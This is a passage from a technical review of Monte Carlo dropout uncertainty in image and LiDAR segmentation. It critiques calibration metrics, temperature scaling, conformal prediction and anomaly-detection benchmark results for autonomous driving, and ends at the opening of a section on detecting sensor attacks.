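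Even a perfectly calibrated network would show this gap. Suppose it gives 1,000 voxels a probability of 0.01, and ten of them are tumour, as predicted. The selection discards the 990 background voxels and keeps the ten, so the bin shows a gap of 0.99. These bins in effect count missed tumour instead of measuring calibration. The reported ECE stayed between 0.888 and 0.948 for probability thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30, but moving the threshold does not solve the problem as long as the selection keeps every true tumour voxel.

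Even with this inflation, an ECE of 0.915 does not fit a Dice score of 0.714. The ECE cannot exceed the average distance between the predicted probability and the true label, which is 1 for tumour and 0 otherwise. If the network marks voxels above 0.5 as tumour, this distance is at most 0.5 for a correctly marked tumour voxel and at most 1 for a missed or falsely marked one. A Dice of 0.714 means about 0.8 wrong voxels for each correctly marked one, so the ECE can be at most (0.5 + 0.8) / 1.8, or about 0.72. Some mismatch is possible because the Dice is averaged over patients while the ECE pools their voxels, but the pooled Dice would have to be below 0.3 for the ECE to reach 0.915.

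The reliability curve is better evidence of poor calibration because each bin above 0.1 includes every voxel whose predicted probability falls in it. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the curve for the enhancing tumour was almost flat at about 0.40, so a voxel with a predicted probability of 0.2 was tumour about as often as one with 0.8.

The entropy finding does not depend on the ECE, since entropy is computed from the passes without labels or bins. When the researchers plotted each patient's entropy against the error in the enhancing tumour, UNet-Res had near-zero entropy even for patients with a Dice error above 40%, so no entropy threshold could have picked out the bad cases. SegResNet's entropy rose with the error. Its median Dice for the whole tumour was 0.835 in the quarter of patients with the highest entropy, compared with 0.925 in the quarter with the lowest, so a doctor could use SegResNet's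 entropy to decide which scans to check first.

Surprisingly, the more useful signal came from the network trained without regard to the Bayesian derivation. This shows that training with dropout is not enough to make the uncertainty useful in every region, but not that adding dropout later is better, because the two networks also differed in architecture and training.

### The SAM2 benchmark

Landgraf and colleagues measured both properties on street scenes, using the smaller version of their SAM2 model. They compared an ordinary single pass, ten passes of MC dropout at a rate of 0.2, a sub-ensemble, and test-time augmentation. The sub-ensemble has one shared encoder and ten separately initialised decoders, which gives it some of the diversity of a deep ensemble with less computation. Test-time augmentation runs the same network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image and averages the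 results.

They set the threshold at the median predictive entropy of each image, which flags half of its pixels. Random flagging would therefore catch 50% of errors. In the table, "errors caught" is p(uncertain given inaccurate).

| Method | Clear: ECE | Clear: errors caught | Rain: ECE | Rain: errors caught | Fog: ECE | Fog: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.95% | 76.2% | 5.09% | 80.9% | 3.09% | 80.1% |
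| MC dropout | 1.30% | 80.2% | 5.33% | 78.3% | 5.67% | 81.4% |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.65% | 91.7% | 7.07% | 83.2% | 4.82% | 89.5% |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.76% | 81.3% | 0.84% | 83.9% | 7.46% | 77.4% |

Compared with a single pass, MC dropout made the probabilities slightly worse and the ranking slightly better in clear weather. In fog, it caught only 1.3 percentage points more errors, while the ECE almost doubled. In rain, it was worse on both measures. The sub-ensemble caught more errors than MC dropout in all three conditions, but its probabilities were the worst of the four methods in rain. Test-time augmentation had the lowest ECE in rain and the highest in fog, so good calibration in one kind of bad weather did not mean good calibration in another.

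The results were reversed on NYUv2, a set of photographs of rooms. MC dropout lowered the ECE from 16.8% to 13.2%, but it also lowered the share of errors caught from 81.3% to 77.3% and the mIoU from 43.6% to 38.2%. Landgraf and colleagues advise caution with these figures because all the methods segmented the rooms poorly. The tables give one value per method with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

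MC dropout was the slowest method, at 656 milliseconds per Cityscapes image, compared with 59 for a single pass, 203 for test-time augmentation and 315 for the sub-ensemble. Running the encoder once and reusing its features might have avoided much of this time, because the only dropout layer in the paper's description of the model is in the small output head.

### When averaging passes improves calibration

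*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports a far larger benefit. On its segmentation task, MC dropout reduced ECE from 0.245 to 0.038 and raised the Dice score from 0.736 to 0.764.

The difference probably depends on how overconfident the network was to begin with. If two passes assign road probabilities of 0.99 and 0.61, the average is 0.80. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the passes disagree, which corrects an overconfident network but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident. With an ECE of 0.95%, the SAM2 model had little overconfidence to remove in clear weather. Its results in rain and fog are harder to explain, because ECE does not show whether the remaining error is over- or underconfidence.

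*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* also gives the single-pass network an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for finding errors and concludes that uncertainty estimation requires randomness at test time. This conclusion does not follow, because only mutual information is zero everywhere for a single pass, and entropy can still rank errors. In Mukhoti and Gal's test, the entropy of the network without dropout flagged 71% of inaccurate patches.

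The averaging method also affects the stated probability. *DA-Cal* (2026) studies calibration when a segmentation network moves to a new kind of scene. Its MC dropout baseline averages the raw scores of five passes before applying the softmax, rather than averaging the probabilities. Suppose there are only two classes, and the raw score for road is higher than the other class's by 6 in one pass and equal to it in another. Averaging the probabilities gives road 0.75, while averaging the raw scores first gives 0.95. Calibration results for the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

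More passes do not necessarily improve calibration. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) used two passes of DeepLab-v3+ for most experiments and found no improvement with up to 20. Higher dropout rates improved calibration but made the segmentation less accurate.

### Rare classes in an average over pixels

Because ECE averages over all pixels, large and easy classes dominate it. Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026), in *Invascal*, report the ECE for each class on laser scans of rural Australian roads in the rain. They ran 50 stochastic passes through SalsaNext, a LiDAR segmentation network with dropout in its encoder and decoder.

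| Method | All points | Person | Pavement | Car | Scans per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 4.8% | 62.9% | 40.7% | 4.6% | 70.8 |
| MC dropout | 3.9% | 54.5% | 35.1% | 1.2% | 3.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.7% | 57.5% | 37.6% | 4.2% | 71.3 |

The calibration error for people was about fourteen times the overall ECE of 3.9%, which looks acceptable on its own. MC dropout improved calibration for every class shown, substantially for cars, but the probabilities for people remained practically useless.

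A network can have a low ECE even when its accuracy has collapsed, so selecting by ECE can favour one that hardly recognises pedestrians. Turacan and colleagues also tested evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. On a set of suburban scans, one evidential loss reduced SalsaNext's ECE from 6.0% to 2.5%, but it also reduced the intersection over union for people from 63.7% to 3.7%.

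### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(f_k / T) / Σ_r exp(f_r / T).

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out. For the pixel with raw scores of 6 for road, 1 for pavement and 0 for car, the probability of road is 0.99 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 2 and 0.66 at T = 4. The order of the classes never changes, so a single-pass network keeps its labels and accuracy. One chooses T after training to maximise the likelihood of the correct labels in a validation set.

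Using a single temperature reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Their most flexible alternative, which transforms the raw scores with a full matrix, overfitted the validation set and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Segmentation provides many more validation labels, one per pixel, and local temperature scaling, a baseline in *DA-Cal*, uses them to learn a separate temperature for each pixel.

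*Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2020) divides the raw scores in each MC dropout pass by the temperature T, applies the softmax and then averages the results. This also changes the disagreement between passes. If half the passes give road a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01, the mutual information is 0.92 bits. At T = 2, the probabilities become 0.91 and 0.09, and the mutual information falls to 0.56 bits. An engineer who recalibrates a network therefore has to reset any alarm threshold based on disagreement.

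Laves and colleagues measure calibration with a variant of ECE that compares the error rate with the entropy divided by its maximum. They report that scaling greatly reduces this calibration error, but the measure is flawed because entropy is not an error rate. A two-class prediction with a probability of 0.9 should be wrong 10% of the time, yet its normalised entropy is 0.47, so a perfectly calibrated network would appear miscalibrated. Laves and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that entropy does not generally match the error rate. Turacan and colleagues use a similar measure alongside ordinary ECE.

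Temperature scaling removes much of MC dropout's advantage in calibration. Mukhoti and Gal found that the best temperature was 4.7 for the network without dropout and 3.1 for MC dropout, so the dropout network needed less correction. After scaling, the two networks' ECEs were almost equal, at 1.8% and 1.6%. Turacan and colleagues found that temperature scaling matched 50 dropout passes on overall ECE and ran about twenty times as fast. Repeated passes are hard to justify if an engineer needs only calibrated probabilities on familiar data. Ranking is a better reason to run them, since Mukhoti and Gal still saw a clear gain there.

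### Training the uncertainty

Scaling with a single temperature adjusts every confident prediction in the same way, whether or not that confidence is justified. Learned calibration instead trains the network to lower its confidence on inputs where it tends to be wrong.

The Invascal method of Turacan and colleagues adds a second output for each laser point, a strength s, next to the usual class probabilities π_k. With K classes, the final probability is

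p_k = (1 + s π_k) / (K + s).

When s is large, p_k is close to π_k, and when s is zero, all classes are equally likely. With three classes and π = 0.90 for the top class, the final probability is 0.85 at s = 30 but only 0.48 at s = 1. During training, the target for s depends on the probability the network gave to the correct class, so s becomes small where that probability tends to be low. On the Australian scans, this reduced the overall ECE to 2.8% in a single pass, at 65 scans per second, but the ECE for people was 54.2%, almost the same as with MC dropout.

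Another option is to build uncertainty quality into the training loss. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, describe an earlier loss that rewards predictions for being either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, much like Mukhoti and Gal's third measure. They object that it treats slightly and extremely overconfident errors as the same kind of failure. Their own loss grows with the distance between a prediction's uncertainty and a target curve that sets how much uncertainty should accompany each level of confidence. After training, they adjust the result with two temperatures for different regions of confidence and uncertainty. They tested the method on medical image classification with Bayesian networks that learn a separate variance for each weight, so its value for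 MC dropout in segmentation is still open.

### Conformal prediction

Temperature scaling and learned calibration improve the probabilities but do not guarantee any error rate. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by replacing the single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any network and any uncertainty score, including scores from MC dropout.

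The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for an error rate α.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network has not trained on.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the network does badly, for example 1 minus the probability of the correct class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, output every class whose score is at most q.

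With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.6, the set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 0.4. With a lower probability threshold, an ambiguous kerb pixel might get the set "road or pavement".

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. This holds, for instance, if they are independent draws from the same source. When all the scores are ranked, the score of the new input's correct class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It has a 90% probability of landing in the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. The proof doesn't require the network to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated, but a bad network produces large sets.

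Doyle used held-out data to apply a conformal correction to the MC dropout intervals from his treatment-effect experiments. Calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.005 on the data with a strong shift and from 0.130 to 0.022 on the data with a mild shift.

Segmentation makes the guarantee harder to use. Predictions for neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so a million pixels from twenty photographs provide far less independent evidence than a million separate examples. The 90% also holds only on average, so a method could meet the target while including the correct class for nearly all road pixels but few pedestrian pixels.

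*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* addresses the second problem by calibrating each predicted class separately. The method is a form of selective prediction, since it rejects uncertain pixels instead of producing sets of labels. For each class, it picks the highest uncertainty limit that keeps the error rate among accepted calibration pixels below the target. The researchers tested three networks on street scenes they filmed from bicycles in Lisbon, with the classes path, object and background.

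This rule has weaker support than the rank argument because the error rate among accepted pixels does not necessarily fall steadily as the limit becomes stricter. If the network is confident in its wrong predictions, a stricter limit may remove mainly correct pixels. This seems to have happened with SegFormer, one of the three networks. Its error rate on accepted path pixels stayed high even on test images from Lisbon, and the paper concludes that the uncertainty scores did not capture these failures.

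The guarantee no longer holds when the test data stop resembling the calibration data. Suppose the engineer calibrates in clear weather and q is 0.6. In fog, the network may give the correct class a probability below 0.4 on 30% of pixels, so the sets contain the correct class only 70% of the time instead of 90%. The proof relies on a new score being equally likely to take any position in the ranking, but scores from fog tend to land near the top. The procedure gives no sign of this, because it has no correct labels for the fog images. In the Lisbon study, error control also weakened when the researchers moved to a different set of photographs.

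Temperature scaling has the same limitation. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted to clear weather may not suit fog. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) offers some encouraging evidence. It found that the architectures that were best calibrated on familiar images were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. The SAM2 benchmark, which compared uncertainty methods on one architecture, did not show this pattern. The sub-ensemble had the lowest ECE of the four methods in clear weather and the highest in rain.

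Recalibrating on labelled images from the new conditions can restore the guarantee for those conditions. But the vehicle first has to detect that conditions have changed, and it cannot rely on the old calibration to do so.

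## Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar scenes

A vehicle whose probabilities were right in clear weather has to detect both the arrival of fog and a sofa in the lane on a clear day. Premise 4 covers both cases because it concerns any unfamiliar input, but they should affect the uncertainty map differently, and researchers test them with different data.

### What each should do to the map

A sofa on an ordinary street should produce one compact bright region in the uncertainty map, covering the whole sofa and leaving the rest of the map unchanged. Fog should raise uncertainty over most of the image, especially where it hides the most detail. An engineer would look for the sofa by applying a threshold to each pixel's uncertainty, and for the fog by computing one uncertainty score for the whole image.

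Benchmarks for unfamiliar objects deliberately distinguish them from unfamiliar scenes. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, an object is an anomaly only if it fits none of the classes in the training data, so a car in a colour the network has never seen does not count. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) adds synthetic fog to the ordinary parts of some test images. A method that responds to the fog loses points for false alarms, although the same response would be useful in a test of weather detection.

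An unfamiliar scene can also make an unfamiliar object harder to detect. Suppose that on a dry day the uncertainty is 0.05 for the road and 0.4 for a sofa, so a threshold of 0.2 flags only the sofa. If snow raises the road's uncertainty to 0.5, the same threshold flags the whole lane and no longer separates the sofa from the road.

### How a sofa goes unnoticed

Sometimes the network assigns an unfamiliar object to the same known class under every dropout mask. Blum and colleagues show a street scene with a tiger, which a segmentation network labels "person" with high confidence. They used a single pass, but more passes may not change the result. Suppose the raw score for "person" leads the next class by between 5 and 11, depending on which units are dropped. If only those two classes are in contention, the probability of "person" stays between 0.993 and almost exactly 1 despite the wide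 variation in raw scores, and the uncertainty map is as dark on the tiger as on a real pedestrian.

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of error in laser scans. The networks it tested often labelled large unfamiliar objects as pedestrians or vehicles, and in one scan a chair on the road was labelled "other-vehicle" with high certainty. The paper suggests that the surroundings partly cause these errors, since the objects appear where the network expects familiar ones.

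In other cases the object scores higher than the road, but ordinary edges score higher still. Suppose an image of two million pixels has 40,000 on the outlines of familiar things and 2,000 on a sofa. If half of the outline pixels score above the sofa, any threshold low enough to catch the sofa also flags at least 20,000 harmless pixels, and at most about 9% of the flagged pixels are sofa. The sofa's outline may also score high while its interior scores low, in which case it looks like any parked car on the uncertainty map.

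### How anomaly benchmarks score a map

In an anomaly segmentation benchmark, each method scores every pixel in a set of street images. Human annotators have marked the pixels of unfamiliar objects, and the benchmark measures how well the scores separate these pixels from the rest. The usual training set is Cityscapes.

Fishyscapes has three test sets. For the Static set, Blum and colleagues pasted cut-out cows, sofas, aeroplanes and similar objects into Cityscapes photographs. They made the Web set the same way, but with new objects from the internet. The design calls for a new version of this set every three months, so that nobody can tune a method to the objects in advance. The Lost & Found set contains real photographs of small hazards, taken in housing areas, industrial areas and car parks.

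*SegmentMeIfYouCan* uses only real photographs and has two main sets. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 pictures from the web, with animals, unusual vehicles and other anomalies anywhere in the image. RoadObstacle21 has 327 pictures of objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on the road ahead, and only the road area is scored. The test labels for both benchmarks are secret.

When unfamiliar pixels are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, as with rare errors. Suppose an image set has 100 anomalous pixels and a million ordinary ones, and that 1,000 of the ordinary pixels score above all the anomalous ones. The AUROC is 0.999, but even the best threshold gives at least ten false alarms for each correct alarm.

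The main measure is therefore average precision (AP), which *SegmentMeIfYouCan* calls the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. To compute AP, one sorts the pixels by score, takes the precision at each anomalous pixel down the list, and averages these values. If a list of ten pixels has anomalies in places 1 and 4, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the AP is 75%. In the example with a million ordinary pixels, the AP is about 5%. Random scores give an AP close to the share of anomalous pixels, which can be far below 1%.

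The benchmarks also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), which is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. Lower is better, and scoring pixels at random gives 95%.

### MC dropout on the image benchmarks

The first results, from 2019, favoured MC dropout. Blum and colleagues tested Mukhoti and Gal's Bayesian version of DeepLab-v3+, using mutual information as the score.

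| Method | Static: AP | Static: FPR95 | Lost & Found: AP | Lost & Found: FPR95 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.5% | 95.0% | 0.3% | 95.0% | – |
| Maximum softmax probability | 12.9% | 39.8% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 80.3% |
| Entropy of a single pass | 15.4% | 39.8% | 2.9% | 44.8% | 80.3% |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 48.7% | 15.5% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 73.8% |
| Void classifier | 45.0% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 22.1% | 70.4% |
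| Learned embedding density | 62.1% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 47.2% | 80.3% |

The void classifier learns an extra class from pixels that the Cityscapes annotators left unlabeled. Learned embedding density fits a statistical model to the network's internal features on training images and flags features that are improbable under that model. Its row shows the variant that combines several layers by taking the least anomalous score.

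MC dropout had more than three times the AP of either single-pass score on both sets, without training on any anomalies. This substantially supports premise 4. However, the network with dropout was 6.5 mIoU points less accurate at segmenting the known classes. Its AP on the real photographs was also only 9.8%, and catching 95% of the anomalous pixels there meant flagging more than a third of the ordinary ones.

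*SegmentMeIfYouCan* repeated the comparison in 2021 with more varied photographs, and the advantage over the softmax score disappeared.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21: AP | RoadAnomaly21: FPR95 | RoadObstacle21: AP | RoadObstacle21: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| MC dropout | 28.9% | 69.5% | 3.7% | 50.6% |
| Ensemble | 17.7% | 91.1% | 1.1% | 77.2% |
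| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 25.9% | 37.2% | 4.7% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |

MC dropout and the softmax score performed about equally well on RoadAnomaly21, but MC dropout was far worse on RoadObstacle21. The ensemble came last on both sets and was close to chance on RoadAnomaly21, where random scores would give about 14%. This is surprising, since ensemble members should disagree more usefully than dropout passes. Entrants choose their own segmentation network, so some of the differences in results may come from the networks.

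Of the two dedicated methods, image resynthesis generates a new picture of the scene and compares it with the original to find differences, on the theory that the generator reproduces known objects better than unknown ones. The other, maximised entropy, trains the segmentation network on additional pictures of objects from outside the known classes, and rewards it for spreading its probabilities evenly across the known classes on those objects. This gives it an advantage over MC dropout, because the network was trained on examples of unfamiliar objects, though not necessarily the ones in the test.

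*SegmentMeIfYouCan* also counts whole objects, so that large objects do not outweigh small ones. It uses the best threshold for each method, joins touching flagged pixels into regions, and discards very small regions. With a required overlap of 25%, MC dropout found 37 of the 388 obstacles on RoadObstacle21 and produced 2,782 false regions. The softmax score found 133 obstacles with 1,494 false regions, and maximised entropy found 252 with 151 false regions. On RoadAnomaly21, MC dropout found 87 of the 262 objects and the softmax score found 58, but MC dropout produced nearly twice as many false regions.

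The false regions on RoadObstacle21 must lie on the road itself, because the benchmark ignores everything outside it. The outlines of buildings, parked cars and pedestrians therefore cannot be the cause. The set includes dirty and snowy roads and pictures taken at night, and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* says that methods that compare features with those of Cityscapes do poorly because the road surfaces are unfamiliar. MC dropout may have the same problem, responding to an unfamiliar scene when the test rewards only the detection of unfamiliar objects. The results on Lost & Found fit this explanation. Its photographs come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes and show clear weather, and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* reports a higher AP on them for MC dropout than for the softmax score (36.2% against 30.1% on the larger of two versions).

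Entropy is a stronger single-pass score than the maximum softmax probability. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher AP for the entropy of an ordinary pass than for MC dropout on all three of its datasets: 47.1% against 36.8% on Lost & Found, 28.4% against 4.9% on RoadObstacle21, and 30.0% against 28.9% on RoadAnomaly21. Since the entropy of one pass takes almost no extra computation, these figures give little reason to run MC dropout for this purpose. The only contrary result is in the Fishyscapes table, where mutual information beat single-pass entropy by a wide margin.

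### Unfamiliar objects in laser scans

Nekrasov and colleagues built a similar benchmark for LiDAR. They drove a car with a 128-beam scanner past buckets, chairs, surfboards and computer monitors, and labelled every laser point. They had placed most of these objects on quiet roads themselves. Their MC dropout baseline uses dropout in the attention layers of a transformer decoder and runs the decoder 50 times. They compared it with an ensemble of three networks and with the maximum logit, the highest raw score from a single pass.

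| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.845 | 81.5% | 0.95% | 26.1% |
| MC dropout | 0.615 | 82.4% | 0.11% | 2.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.867 | 58.1% | 5.17% | 16.8% |

MC dropout found about one object in forty-four, possibly because dropout acts only in the decoder, so all 50 passes share the features from the earlier layers. The ensemble did much better by AP, and Nekrasov and colleagues attribute its lower false-positive rate to disagreement between the separately trained networks. This is the reverse of the ensemble's result on photographs.

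Even the better figures are far from practical use. *ReinSeg* (2026) reports 87,499 anomalous points among about 194 million in the validation scans, or roughly 45 in an average scan of 99,000 points. Random scores would therefore have an AP of about 0.05%. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AP of 0.17% and an FPR95 of 79.8% for MC dropout on these scans. To catch 95% of the anomalous points in an average scan, MC dropout would have to flag about 79,000 ordinary ones.

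### Where the field has moved

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly treats MC dropout as a baseline. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups the competing methods by whether they require retraining the segmentation network, collecting examples of unfamiliar objects, or training an additional network. MC dropout can avoid all three if the network already contains dropout, which helps explain why people still try it.

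Several newer methods use models trained to connect images with text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) builds on Mask2Anomaly, a transformer for this task, and raises its AP by 6.4 points on RoadAnomaly21 and from 46.0% to 69.5% on a Lost and Found subset. Much of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms on ordinary background, where dropout maps have trouble. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) uses open-vocabulary segmentation, which replaces a fixed list of classes with text descriptions, and produces anomaly regions without a threshold.

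Another approach uses a single network and a single pass but changes the training. Brosch and colleagues use an evidential method, which treats low total evidence for the known classes as high uncertainty. Their best setting for RoadAnomaly21 reached an AP of 54.3%, nearly twice that of MC dropout, without any examples of anomalies. The same setting reached 30.7% on RoadObstacle21, but small changes to the weights in the training loss lowered that figure to between 3% and 20%, so the method needs careful tuning.

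Anomaly detectors that work well on photographs can fail on other sensors. RbA, which flags pixels that no predicted object region covers, is a strong method for photographs. When Nekrasov and colleagues adapted it to laser scans, it had an AP of 0.81% and an FPR95 of 100%.

### Paired images in U-SEG

The benchmarks above compare methods that differ in network, training and score, whereas *U-SEG* changes one factor at a time. All its experiments use Mask2Former with one of three backbones (the part of the network that extracts features): the convolutional ResNet50, the transformer Swin-B or the foundation model DINOv2. The study trains each network on Cityscapes or on VIPER, a set of simulated street scenes, and also tests it on the other dataset.

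For each network, *U-SEG* tests 39 ways of making predictions. One is an ordinary single pass. The others take several samples by running three, five or ten passes with MC dropout, flipping or rescaling the image, reusing up to five earlier video frames, or combining these methods. Dropout acts only in one part of the output head, at a rate of 0.1. The study repeats everything with three random seeds.

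To test the response to unfamiliar objects, *U-SEG* uses pairs of Cityscapes images that are identical except for an object of an unknown class added to one of them. It computes one uncertainty score per image and measures by AUROC how well the scores separate the images with an added object from those without. Pairing avoids a common flaw in such tests, where the unfamiliar images can score higher simply because they show busier streets, which contain more edges.

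Sampling fairly consistently improved detection by double-digit percentages over the best single-pass score for the same network, including for networks tested away from their own training data. Mutual information was clearly the best of eleven uncertainty measures, which agrees with the Fishyscapes result and gives premise 2 some support. The most impressive gains came from earlier video frames, but *U-SEG* calls these partly an artefact. The added object is missing from the earlier frames, so the samples are bound to disagree about it.

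Sampling was less reliable in the study's other tasks. It often improved calibration for semantic segmentation, but it could be worse than a single pass at recognising badly segmented images in panoptic segmentation, where the network must also distinguish individual objects of the same class. No combination of dataset and backbone gave a repeatable advantage, and DINOv2 tended to be worse than the other backbones at detecting the added objects. *U-SEG* recommends starting with a single-pass baseline.

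The gains on paired images have several limitations. They are relative, so a 10% improvement might mean an AUROC of 0.66 instead of 0.60. The study picks the best uncertainty measure for each method after seeing the results, which can favor sampling because it has eleven measures to choose from and a single pass has six. Adding any object, even a familiar one such as a car, also adds outlines to the image. Without pairs that add a familiar object, one cannot tell how much of the increase is due to unfamiliarity. The vehicle also cannot locate the object from a score for the whole image.

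### Monitoring a whole scene

MC dropout should detect whole-scene changes better than single unfamiliar objects, because the signal does not have to stand out against edges elsewhere in the image. For example, the dropout predictions of Kendall and Gal's road-scene network disagreed almost nine times as much on photographs of rooms as on road scenes. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) is the most developed proposal for using this signal on the road. Its monitor would estimate how well the segmentation network is doing while the car drives, and would warn the driver or slow the car when the estimate is poor.

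They trained DeepLab-v3+ on daytime or clear-weather street photographs from the BDD10K dataset, then inserted dropout after every convolutional layer without retraining. Each image gets five passes at a dropout rate of 0.2. Instead of averaging probabilities, they let each pass vote for its top class. If class i receives v_i of the n votes at a pixel, the uncertainty is

u = 1 − exp(v_max / n) / Σ_i exp(v_i / n),

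where v_max is the largest number of votes and the sum runs over the classes with at least one vote. Five equal votes give 0, a split of four to one gives 0.35, and three to two gives 0.45. A single dissenting pass thus has most of the effect of an almost even split. Passes that all favour road by the narrowest margin count as certain. The score for the image is the average over its pixels.

Vogt and colleagues compared this score with the actual segmentation error of each image. For one network, the rank correlation was 0.68 for daytime images, 0.77 at night and 0.68 at dawn. For the network trained in clear weather, it was 0.74 in clear weather, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. The score thus ranked images about as well in the new conditions as in the familiar ones. This shows that a monitor that needs little compute and no retraining can pick out the images on which a network does badly,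 even in unfamiliar conditions. In their night example, large parts of the sky and the poorly lit road were uncertain, roughly as they should be in an unfamiliar scene. Object edges were bright on the uncertainty maps both by day and at night.

However, these correlations compare images within one condition. An alarm for changed conditions depends on how often a night image scores higher than a day image, which these correlations do not measure.

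The monitor is practical because it needs little computation. Vogt and colleagues propose running one dropout pass on each video frame and comparing the votes across several successive frames. This adds some false disagreement because the car moves between frames. At 30 frames per second, nine passes on one frame gave an average uncertainty of 0.035, while one pass on each of nine frames gave 0.065. A threshold would therefore have to account for the car's speed and the frame rate. They also found that the segmentation error was 0.21 both without dropout and with dropout rates up to 0.4, so the car could use the dropout passes directly as its predictions.

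Vogt and colleagues compare MC dropout with an ordinary single pass only on rotated MNIST digits, not on the road scenes. As the digits turned towards 90 degrees, the network's performance fell by over 90%, while its confidence, measured as the average top score, fell by only 14%. They conclude that confidence is unreliable. But the rank correlation with the error was about 0.84 for confidence and 0.93 for MC dropout, so confidence still fell fairly steadily as the errors increased, and a threshold can work even though the range was narrower.

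### Comparisons from outside segmentation

*Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Khanal and Zhou, 2026) made the missing comparison in another field. Its network recognises actions such as sitting down from the positions of a person's joints. The network learned from 3D studio recordings and reached 63.2% accuracy on new people recorded there. Accuracy fell to 1.6% on 29,005 exercise sequences from ordinary gym videos, which have no depth information.

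The table shows how well each score separated the gym sequences from the studio recordings.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MC dropout, predictive entropy over 20 passes | 0.81 |
| Distance from the training features | 0.90 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.98 |

MC dropout took twenty times the computation of a single pass and performed worst. It did only slightly better, at 0.83, on a set of videos with entirely different actions. Khanal and Zhou found that the network's features placed the gym sequences in the middle of the clusters for known actions. They argue that dropout has no basis for indicating uncertainty about such inputs, though the other scores separated them using the same kind of network.

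They also varied the number of passes from 5 to 30. More passes did not improve accuracy, and the error rate among the network's most confident predictions stayed near 100%. They did not report whether more passes changed the AUROC.

Khanal and Zhou warn that a high AUROC does not make a system safe, because even among the more confident half of the gym predictions, over 99% were wrong. The warning is reasonable, but this figure is weak evidence for it. Only 1.6% of all the gym predictions were correct, so even a perfect ranking would have left 96.8% of the confident half wrong. No uncertainty score could have made the network useful in the gym. An alarm could at most have flagged the videos as unfamiliar and rejected nearly all of them, and the AUROC measures its ability to do that.

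In some tests, MC dropout performs about as well as the softmax confidence from a single pass. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers, objects from other classes and random noise. The average AUROC was 0.873 for the mutual information of 20 dropout passes, 0.867 for the maximum softmax probability, and 0.883 for an ensemble of five. The distance to the nearest training images in feature space, which takes one pass and a search, scored 0.897. The dropout network also classified images more accurately than the ordinary network (93.0% against 87.1%), so its 0.006 lead over the maximum softmax probability may have nothing to do with the repeated passes.

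## Uncertainty maps as an alarm for sensor attacks

There are separate reasons to expect MC dropout to work against attacks, even though the benchmarks for unfamiliar objects gave it little support. A sofa in the lane reflects light and laser pulses much as a car does, but an attacker who injects laser pulses can produce a scan that no real scene would, such as one with returns from behind a solid wall. A network trained on genuine scans has had no training on that pattern, so its predictions may well differ from one dropout pass to the next. An alarm based on this disagreement would need no examples of attacks, which is useful because a vehicle may face one that nobody has published. It would also show which part of the scan to distrust.

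Hallyburton and colleagues make this case most directly, with a network that estimates which areas a LiDAR sensor can see.

### Estimating what a laser scanner can see

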